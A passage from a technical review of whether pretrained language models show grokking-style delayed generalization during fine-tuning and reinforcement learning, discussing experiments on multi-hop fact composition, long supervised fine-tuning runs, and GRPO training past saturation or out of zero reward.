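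Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss, which becomes too small after memorization to change the weights much. If they are right, training for more steps may not help unless something else keeps the weights changing. Their proposed fix has less support than this explanation. It adds an extra loss that makes the middle layers resemble later ones, and they report that it nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for Qwen2.5. In Shi's tests on edited facts, however, the same method did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three models.

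### Structures that pretraining provides

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, explain how a new fact can become useful almost at once. Suppose that a model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". They divide the work among three groups of components:

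- Upstream components recognize that the sentence is about John Doe and pass this on.
- Informative components hold the new link from John Doe to Tokyo. These are the ones whose weights fine-tuning needs to change.
- Downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese, using what the model learned in pretraining.

The upstream and downstream groups are called extractive structures. If pretraining has already built them, fine-tuning only has to store the fact where they can retrieve it.

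Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7b by teaching it 20 new facts. In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop, as in the John Doe example. In the other, it was the second hop. For example, the model learned who the mayor of Tokyo was, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. They measured the correct answer's rank among the 20 possible answers, where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 9.5. They also froze parts of the model during fine-tuning.

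| Layers frozen | Rank when the new fact is the first hop | Rank when the new fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

When either the early or the late layers were frozen, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly but could use them in only one of the two hop positions. Ordinary fine-tuning stores facts in both groups of layers, so the model can use them in either position. In standard transformers trained from scratch, by contrast, an isolated fact never becomes usable as a second hop. However, ranking 20 options is an easier test than producing the answer freely, and the second-hop result was weaker in the other pretrained models tested.

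Feng and colleagues think that these structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then reduce its loss by learning to extract the stored fact instead of memorizing the consequence separately. If so, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on facts and implications about 80 people, then on only the facts about 20 others. In every case, OLMo learned all the training sentences. But it inferred the other 20 people's animals much better if it had learned the first 80 people's facts before their implications, or mixed with them, than if the implications had come first.

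In a further test, they isolated the weight change from training on the implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the answers implied by those facts improved from 9.1 to 1.1. In a control that transferred the change from training on the implications alone, the rank was 8.4. The weight change therefore contained a reusable way to get from a city to its animal, along with some memorized answers.

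These experiments show nothing resembling a grokking delay. Fine-tuning on 20 facts lasted eight epochs, or roughly 20 steps, and the rank of the implications improved within that time. *Opening the Black Box* concludes that models acquire implicit multi-hop reasoning through grokking. That conclusion is too general, at least for fine-tuning, where a model can use structures it already has. This does not explain how those structures first formed in pretraining.

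The result is sensitive to the learning rate. At 0.00001, OLMo learned the facts as well as at 0.000003 but was much worse at inferring their implications. Failure at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't make these inferences. A model may also recall an old fact without being able to generalize from it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that support further generalization from "inert" facts that a model can only recall. Recall predicted generalization less well than whether a simple linear readout could recover the fact before fine-tuning.

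### Exposure to compositions in pretraining

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled the pretraining data. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text included everyone's biography, but only half of the people also appeared in compositional sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person. Karmim and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models on this text, then used LoRA to fine-tune them on questions about three quarters of the people who had appeared in compositional sentences.

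Without compositional sentences in pretraining, models of three sizes (up to 774 million parameters) correctly answered 93 to 94% of single-fact questions about the unexposed people but almost no two-hop questions. The best mixture of compositional sentences raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on exposed people who were not in the fine-tuning questions. Two-hop accuracy on unexposed people stayed at 1 to 2% with all nine mixtures. Sentences that named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") did not help by themselves.

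Karmim and colleagues conclude that implicit multi-hop reasoning requires exposure to compositions in pretraining. The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the test questions were held out of fine-tuning but their answers may have appeared in pretraining. If the pretraining data states that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, the model can answer a question about where that friend was born from memory. Such recall would also explain why sentences without the friend's name helped most and why three-hop accuracy stayed at chance. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable rule.

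The word "necessary" also needs qualification. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama could sometimes combine a new fact about a fictional person, who appeared nowhere in pretraining, with a fact learned in pretraining. However, the bridge entity in those cases was real and had probably appeared in many pretraining contexts. In Karmim and colleagues' data, an unexposed person's friend was always unexposed too, so the design can't separate the effects of exposure on the two hops. Exposure of the second fact may be what matters, as it is in small transformers trained from scratch.

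Full fine-tuning gave a different result from LoRA. Without any compositional pretraining, it reached 99% on two-hop questions about the exposed half, but accuracy on single facts about the other half fell to 1%. The 99% combines people who appeared in the fine-tuning questions with those who did not, so it could be memorization. The drop to 1% shows that a long fine-tuning run can erase facts that a two-hop test needs.

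### Fine-tuning a network that has already grokked

Fine-tuning can also test whether a network that has grokked learns new facts more usefully. He et al. fine-tuned weight-sharing transformers on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities. To prevent forgetting, they included 8,000 old facts and all the two-hop questions those facts support. No two-hop training question used a new fact.

The study compared three networks: one that had grokked, one that had learned the same circuit faster from more varied training questions, and the "fake grokked" one, which did not seem to use the bridge entity to reach its answers.

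| Starting network | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked, with the circuit | Usable at once | Not usable without much more training or data |
| Not grokked, with the circuit | Same as above | Same as above |
| "Fake grokked", without the circuit | Memorized but not usable | Memorized but not usable |

Grokking thus brought no advantage over learning the circuit faster. He and colleagues conclude that a network may have either grokking or the generalizing circuit without the other.

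When the new fact came second, the networks found the bridge entity but could not complete the lookup. According to He and colleagues, completing it required either much more data about the new facts or another grokking phase. Such a phase would literally be grokking during fine-tuning. However, these networks had trained only on artificial symbols, and they share weights across layers, unlike most language models.

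### The missing experiment

Yao and colleagues came close to a direct test when they fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models on large sets of multi-hop questions, but they used short runs and did not measure a grokking delay. A proper test needs a pretrained model, a high two-hop ratio, training far beyond memorization, and a comparison model with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same data.

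A suitable world could have 500 invented entities with 20 facts each, written as English sentences. If 5% of the 10,000 facts appear only on their own, the other 9,500 allow about 180,000 two-hop questions. Training on 68,400 of these questions gives a ratio of 7.2 questions per fact, and training on 4,750 gives 0.5, the ratio Balesni and colleagues used. Doubling the facts per entity at a fixed ratio would halve the share of possible questions in the training set, which would show whether the ratio or that share matters.

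The main test should be in distribution, since that is where small transformers grok. Separate tests with an unfamiliar first fact, an unfamiliar second fact or both would show whether pretraining helps where training from scratch fails. Researchers have to record training accuracy on the two-hop questions separately from recall of single facts.

The run should last at least 50 times as long as memorization. If memorization takes ten passes and each example has about 20 tokens, that is 500 passes and about 800 million tokens, which is feasible for a model with a billion parameters. The main comparison should use full fine-tuning, because LoRA has no natural equivalent in a network with random weights. It should cover several learning rates and random seeds, with and without weight decay strong enough to affect the results. Researchers should save checkpoints throughout and compare training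 on answers alone with training on every token. Zhang and Chen saw generalization appear and then fade when training on every token.

To test whether a late rise in accuracy reflects a two-hop circuit, researchers could replace the bridge entity's vector with another entity's and check whether the answer changes to match. Reading the bridge entity from a middle layer is not enough, since small transformers reach that stage long before they generalize. Researchers could also fine-tune from pretrained weights shuffled at random within each matrix. Shuffling keeps the weight norm but destroys what the model has learned, so this control would separate the effect of the norm from that of pretrained knowledge.

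If the network trained from scratch groks and the pretrained model generalizes while it memorizes, pretraining has removed the delay. If both improve late, grokking still occurs after pretraining, and the two delays can be compared. If only the pretrained model stays at chance, pretraining hinders generalization, perhaps because a large model memorizes too easily. If both stay at chance, the run was too short or the data unsuitable, and the pretrained model's failure is not evidence about grokking.

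## Supervised fine-tuning continued up to and past memorization

Researchers have fine-tuned pretrained models for dozens or hundreds of epochs on tasks other than two-hop reasoning. In several of these runs, performance on unseen tasks kept improving long after the usual signs of overfitting had appeared. Whether this resembles grokking depends on whether the model had already memorized its training data. An improvement at epoch 20 is late for ordinary fine-tuning, but it comes before memorization if the model needs 30 epochs to memorize the data.

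### Gains that end at memorization

Kopiczko and colleagues measured both the improvement and the memorization. They fine-tuned three base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning examples were long worked solutions to problems in maths, coding and other areas, generated by stronger models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of the solution from the question and the tokens before it.

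The researchers fixed training at 51,200 updates with one example per update, so a model could train on 51,200 different examples once or on 400 examples 128 times. They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. After 128 epochs on 400 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, than after one epoch on 51,200.

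To track memorization, they counted how often the model's top prediction matched the next token of the solution in 200 of the training examples. The table shows this token accuracy and the average score on the three tests.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: tokens | Olmo3-7B: tests | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: tests | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
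| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 91.6% | 33.4% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 36.2% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 100% | 38.9% | 100% | 34.4% | 100% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 30.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B gained only 0.4 more points after token accuracy reached 98%. The two Qwen models scored highest shortly before full memorization and lower after it.

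Here the improvement comes during memorization and stops when memorization is complete, the reverse of grokking, where nearly all of it comes afterward. Of the four tests for grokking, the longer runs pass only the first, saturated training accuracy.

Each row of the table is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, however, so the rows don't form a training curve. The runs with more epochs also had fewer examples, so the Qwen models' lower scores at 128 epochs could come from the small number of examples as well as from excessive repetition. In a second set of runs, Olmo3-7B learned from maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With the same 800 examples, going from 8 to 32 epochs raised its average score from 25.4% to 30.1%. Token accuracy in the main experiment depended mainly on the number of epochs, so this gain probably also came as the model approached full memorization.

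These experiments also don't rule out a much later transition. The longest run repeated 200 examples for 256 epochs, about eight times as long as a model needed to reach 100% token accuracy. The two-hop transformers of Wang and colleagues needed about 50 times as long as it took to fit their training data before they generalized. The runs also used no weight decay, which may cause late transitions.

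### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement seems to have come from a simple change in behaviour. The researchers let each model write up to 30,000 tokens per question. Models that had trained for one epoch often reached this limit without giving an answer, and so scored nothing. Kopiczko and colleagues break down the results for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with four attempts at each of 198 questions:

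| Epochs | Examples | Attempts that finished | Correct, out of all attempts | Correct, out of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy tripled, but finished answers were no more likely to be correct. If the one-epoch model had finished 99% of its attempts and kept its 43% success rate, it would have scored slightly higher than the 16-epoch model. But the one-epoch model probably finished mostly on easier questions, so reasoning may have improved somewhat even though the rate in the last column stayed flat. GPQA is also the only test with this breakdown.

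Another experiment makes it less likely that the models improved by learning correct solutions. The researchers divided solutions written by Qwen3-8B into those with right and wrong final answers and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for the model trained on right ones. On the two AIME tests, the difference was less than three points. The benefit therefore did not depend on memorizing correct answers, though a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, and the researchers suggest that such solutions may come from harder problems.

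Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. They did not find the cause of the improvement or examine any circuits. Learning to end a long answer is a form of generalization because it carries over to new questions, but it is not evidence that a rule has replaced memorized answers.

### A fall and recovery before any repetition

Held-out performance can also fall early in fine-tuning and recover later, which looks more like delayed generalization. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, observed this pattern in Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for eight epochs of 80 steps each on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions, all with correct answers. The table gives average scores over three random seeds.

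| Step | Epochs completed | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

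At step 20, training on maths appeared to have badly damaged the model's other abilities. By step 80, coding and science had recovered to above their starting levels. The model had not yet trained on any example twice, so the recovery can't be a move away from examples it had memorized through repetition. Only instruction following took longer, passing its starting level between the second and fourth epochs.

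Weight decay is not a plausible cause either. With a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.01, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.02% over the run.

Response length is a better clue. The average answer to a GPQA question grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so some answers at step 20 probably ended without a conclusion. Ren and colleagues think the model first imitates the length of the worked solutions and only later learns to use checking and backtracking productively. Length doesn't explain everything, because coding answers were longest at step 40, when the coding score had already recovered.

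Recovery depended on several conditions:

- Enough training. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the usual value, the instruction-following score was still only 41.6% after two epochs. Too much training also did harm, but only with aggressive settings. In 16-epoch runs on the same data, scores stayed stable or improved when the learning rate fell over time. When it stayed constant at twice the usual peak, they eventually fell on most tests, including maths.
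- Good solutions. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on short, human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems. These led to little or no recovery, and the coding score ended at 20.4%.
- A capable base model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family fell from 58.9% to 42.9% on MATH500 and ended at 56.2%, still below its starting point. Size was not the only factor, because models of similar size with different pretraining also recovered differently.

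Even capable models did not recover on every measure. Granite-4.1-8B-Base, from another developer, fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH500 and then rose to 92.9%. But its instruction-following score, initially 55.2%, had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety got worse while most scores improved. The model gave fully harmful answers to 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0% before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the long reasoning from the training examples and kept the final solutions, that share rose only to 23.3%.

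Repetition brought a further benefit after the early recovery. With the number of steps and the batch size held constant, eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This agrees with the results of Kopiczko and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues do not relate the gains to training accuracy, so the timing of the gains relative to memorization is unknown. Ren and colleagues also did not analyze circuits. They studied reasoning by counting words and phrases in the model's answers, such as "wait" for backtracking and "check" for verification, and they acknowledge that this does not explain what changed inside the model.

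### Rising loss and rising success

The third case involves agents, language models that act step by step in an environment. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation that the model controls through text commands. They trained it on task types that included cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, then tested it on new examples of those types and on unseen types, such as heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. Before fine-tuning, the model completed about 3% of the tasks of unseen types.

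Training lasted up to 50 epochs, with tests at intervals. Loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest within the first few epochs, then rose steadily. Success in the simulation often kept improving much longer, on both familiar and unseen task types, and in several settings peaked near the end of training. The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and in a version of the method that adds records of past attempts to the model's prompt.

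Loss and success can diverge because they measure different things. The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the demonstrated action, whereas success depends on the action it actually takes. Suppose that a model makes 100 independent choices at two stages of training, and that there is one right answer each time:

- Early on, it gets 60 right and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 in those cases. In the other 40, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3. The average loss is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.20 = 0.79.
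- Later, it gets 75 right with a probability of 0.99. In the other 25, it is confidently wrong and gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.001. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 6.91 = 1.73.

Accuracy has risen from 60% to 75% while the loss has more than doubled, and almost all of the later loss comes from the 25 confident errors. The agents always chose the most probable next token, so greater confidence in an action could change their behaviour only by changing which token ranked first.

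Another reason for the gap in the simulation is that a task can have several good solutions, but each demonstration contains only one. If the model takes a different route to the kitchen and still heats the potato, the run counts as a success. The loss still penalizes the model for departing from the demonstration, and the penalty grows with the probability the model assigns to the other route.

Kopiczko and colleagues found the same divergence. As the number of epochs increased, the loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially while test scores improved, and the models became more certain of their predictions. Greater certainty could help in long answers because the models chose tokens partly at random. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per token of making a slip that ruins the answer, it has less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000 tokens without one. Lowering the chance of a slip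 to 1 in 10,000 raises that to 61%. Real models can notice and correct some slips, so this calculation only illustrates how a small change in certainty can have a large effect over a long answer.

The divergence is a good reason not to choose a checkpoint by validation loss alone, but it is weak evidence of grokking. In modular addition, validation loss eventually drops when the network generalizes, whereas in these fine-tuning runs task success improved while validation loss was still rising.

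It is also unclear whether the agents improved before or after memorization. Ferraz and colleagues report validation loss and task performance at each checkpoint, but neither training accuracy nor a circuit analysis. The lowest validation loss doesn't show when memorization was complete, because validation loss can start rising while a model is still fitting many of its training examples. Some of the gains may have come after saturation, which would make them post-saturation generalization in the broad sense. The curves are harder to interpret because performance sometimes dropped sharply late in training, and because the main test of unseen types contained only 61 tasks, so each one changed the score by 1.6 points. Weight decay was zero here too.

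### Long runs that did not generalize

More training does not always help. The negative results below do not come from fine-tuned language models, but they show what conditions a long training run must meet before its failure to generalize counts as evidence.

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits. The paper's subtitle refers to "pre-trained transformers", but every network started from random weights. The researchers withheld four of the 200 possible expressions from training: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest network, with about 1,460 parameters, learned to answer all four. Networks with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters learned the other 196 expressions but failed on the withheld ones.

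To check for grokking, Barron and White then trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000. It still failed all 40 attempts at the withheld expressions, ten for each. They conclude that memorization was a stable state in their setup and that longer training did not overcome it.

One run on four expressions is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the settings made a late transition unlikely. The learning rate was only 0.000001, a tenth of the peak in the shorter run. Summed over all steps, the learning rates allowed the weights only about ten times as much total movement as in the shorter run, despite 50 times as many steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, the decay timescale was 10 million steps. The run covered about 15% of that, enough for decay alone to shrink the weights by 14%. The weakly decayed addition runs of Truong and colleagues covered the same fraction of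 their decay timescale and also failed.

The shorter runs of the two middle-sized networks are the better evidence. Barron and White repeated them with a weight decay of 0.1. At these networks' peak learning rate of 0.01, the 30,000 steps covered nearly 13 decay timescales. That gave weight decay ample time to reshape the networks, so weak decay can't explain why they still failed on all the withheld expressions. In the original runs, the network with 5,260 parameters briefly got a few of the withheld additions right, then lost this ability after about 5,000 steps.

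The test was not especially hard. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, provide a way to compare the difficulty of such tests. They trained more than 5,000 vision models, some of them pretrained on ordinary photographs, to identify properties such as an object's shape, size and colour. The training images left out some combinations of these properties. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. On unfamiliar ones, accuracy usually fell as the test images shared fewer properties with the closest training images, and no model handled entirely new values well, such as a colour absent from its training. The study measured test accuracy and did not analyse circuits.

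By that standard, 5 + 7 is close to the training data. It has three parts (two digits and an operation) and shares two of them with 5 + 8 and two with 4 + 7. A network can therefore fail on a missing combination even when it has trained on very similar ones.

Capacity may explain why only the smallest network succeeded. Storing 196 answers, each with 19 possible values, takes about 830 bits. By Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, this would fill 73% of the smallest network's capacity but only 20% of the next smallest's. A nearly full network memorizes more slowly, which leaves more time to learn a rule first. The estimate is rough, because Song and Ye's networks learned a different task. The two smallest networks had the same learning rate, so it can't explain the difference between them. Barron and White did not examine circuits, so it is unknown whether the smallest network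 learned a general rule for single digits. On new problems with inputs up to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions.

A small dataset could also make memorization permanent. A set of 196 sums may be below the critical size that Varma and colleagues describe, even though it covers 98% of the table. If so, a long fine-tuning run on a few hundred short answers could fail to generalize for the same reason, unless pretraining has already made the rule easy for the model to use.

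## Reinforcement learning past saturation and out of zero reward

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks each final answer. Researchers have compared two effects in this training to grokking. In one, test scores keep rising after the model has learned to solve its training problem almost every time. In the other, the model fails at nearly everything for hundreds of steps and then suddenly succeeds.

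### How a checked answer trains the model

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. Learning should therefore stop when the model always succeeds or always fails, so improvement from either state needs an explanation.

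### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained heavily on mathematics, on just one problem. It asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The base model could nearly solve it already, since 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. (The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The base model gave that answer about 6% of the time.)

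Each training step used 128 copies of the sail problem with eight answers to each, for a total of 1,024 answers. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks then rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on a geometry problem instead raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The researchers called this post-saturation generalization. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's reasoning on that problem became a mix of correct working and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

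The scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, show when most of the improvement happened in the sail run:

| Step | MATH500 score | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

The model gained 34 of its 38 points by step 60 and the last four gradually over 1,800 steps. Its held-out performance was therefore far from poor when training accuracy saturated. This run clearly passes only one of the four tests for grokking, the one for saturated training accuracy.

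The late gains on the six benchmarks may also be overstated, because the researchers used those same benchmarks to pick steps 1,540 and 2,000, the checkpoints with the highest average scores in their runs.

### What the weight decay ablation can show

Wang, Yang and colleagues also conclude that the effect is not grokking, but for a different reason. They argue that grokking depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay, so they added and removed parts of the training objective to see which mattered. The policy loss is the part that uses the advantages. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the entropy bonus encourages varied output. The table gives the best MATH500 score in each run.

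| Parts of the objective | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Policy loss | 71.8% |
| Policy loss, weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 74.8% |
| Policy loss, entropy bonus | 75.6% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |

Adding weight decay to the policy loss changed the score by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500. But the appendix gives a learning rate of 0.000001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Over 16,000 updates (2,000 steps of eight updates each), decay alone shrinks the weights by only 0.016%. Shrinking them by a factor of e, which is one decay timescale, would have required a weight decay of about 60. The experiment therefore compared no weight decay with almost none, and the scores would have been about the same whether or not decay can cause late generalization in such a model.

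Even a stronger test of weight decay would not have shown whether this was grokking, because small networks can grok without weight decay. The conclusion that it was not grokking is correct, but the evidence for it is the high test score at saturation, not the ablation. The ablation shows that the policy loss produces most of the improvement and that the entropy bonus adds to it.

### How much of the gain is format correction

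The base model failed to give a final answer in the required format on about 40% of the MATH500 questions. It often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. To measure how much of the gain came from fixing this, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong.

| Training | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
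|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Reward for a readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the improvement on MATH500 and two thirds of the average improvement. The entropy bonus produced a similar gain within 20 steps without any reward. A second language model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, and its scores were almost the same as the automatic checker's, so the trained model did more than learn to put existing answers in the right place. It probably learned to reach an answer instead of looping, much as models given supervised fine-tuning on repeated data learned to finish.

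Format correction explains little of the late improvement in the sail run, because the share of correctly formatted answers had already levelled off by step 60. It could explain more in the geometry run, where the reported figures imply an average score of about 26% at step 500. That is below the score reached with the format reward alone, so part of the later 9.9-point gain may have been late format correction.

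### Where the signal comes from after saturation

The entropy bonus kept the model's answers varied enough that it still made occasional mistakes after training accuracy approached 100%. When one answer in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is about −2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each correct answer. Rare mistakes therefore produce a strong signal, and the researchers confirmed that the policy gradient did not vanish after step 100. Without the entropy bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

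Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the solved problem limits exploration. The entropy bonus pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, and the policy loss discourages those that lead to a wrong answer on the training problem. They leave a rigorous test of this to future work. The proposed mechanism doesn't require a shrinking norm or a competition between memorized answers and a rule.

Late improvement was also far from universal. With 1,209 training problems instead of one, test performance began to fall before training accuracy saturated. Almost all runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started getting worse before step 200.

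In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight problems and measured the gains before and after saturation, which they defined as the first step at which the training reward reached 99% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302. It gained 29.7 points on MATH500 before then and at most 1.5 afterwards. These runs had no entropy bonus and lasted only 496 updates, so the results are consistent with the ablation but do not rule out slow gains in a longer run.

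Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct comes closer to the starting conditions for grokking. It saturated at step 55, after a gain of 10.8 points, and did not improve further. A language model that judged its training responses found that many reached the correct answer with reasoning that did not support it. In a separate test with 2,048 problems, Llama fitted deliberately wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it had memorized its training answers.

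No late rise followed, but the run ended after about nine times as many steps as the model took to saturate, which is short for a grokking experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on 43,500 worked examples with explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning, it took longer to saturate on the eight problems and generalized better. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

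Another way to keep learning from problems that the model always solves is to construct failed attempts for them, so that the advantages are no longer zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does this. In a preliminary run of 80 steps, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 22% to 33% as the method added 443 newly solved problems to the pool. If adding failed attempts makes saturated problems useful again, a plateau after saturation may simply reflect a missing training signal.

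### A sudden jump from near-zero reward

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied the opposite problem, in which the model never succeeds. They used puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language, so the pretraining text could not have contained solutions written in it. In the main family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

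Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers tried three kinds of reward:

- A reward only for programs that pass every test case gave no signal, and training went nowhere.
- Partial credit for the share of test cases passed helped at first, but it levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct.
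- Partial credit as a warm-up, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, worked. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then shot up to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking. The curve is shaped like a grokking curve, but it shows the success rate on the training puzzles. That rate was near zero during the plateau, whereas in grokking training accuracy is already high by then. The model could not have memorized solutions, because the training data contained none and the model had hardly produced any of its own. Sun and colleagues do not plot a held-out curve beside the training curve, so readers cannot calculate a grokking delay, and nothing suggests there was one.

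The way GRPO learns from success is enough to explain a long plateau and a sudden rise. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number of groups with at least one success is:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a success, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 39 |

At a 0.01% success rate, the model gets a useful signal about once every 13 steps. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the signal becomes more frequent, and improvement accelerates sharply once successes are common. The all-or-nothing score makes the jump look even steeper. If a program requires 20 correct choices, raising the chance of getting each one right from 70% to 90% raises the chance of a perfect program from 0.08% to 12%.

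Attempts to shorten the plateau fit this explanation. When Sun and colleagues saved successful attempts and reused them in later steps, the jump came earlier, although the model took longer to converge. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also led to an earlier jump but made training less stable. Weight decay is not a plausible cause of the jump, since even a coefficient of 1 would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.02% in 450 steps.

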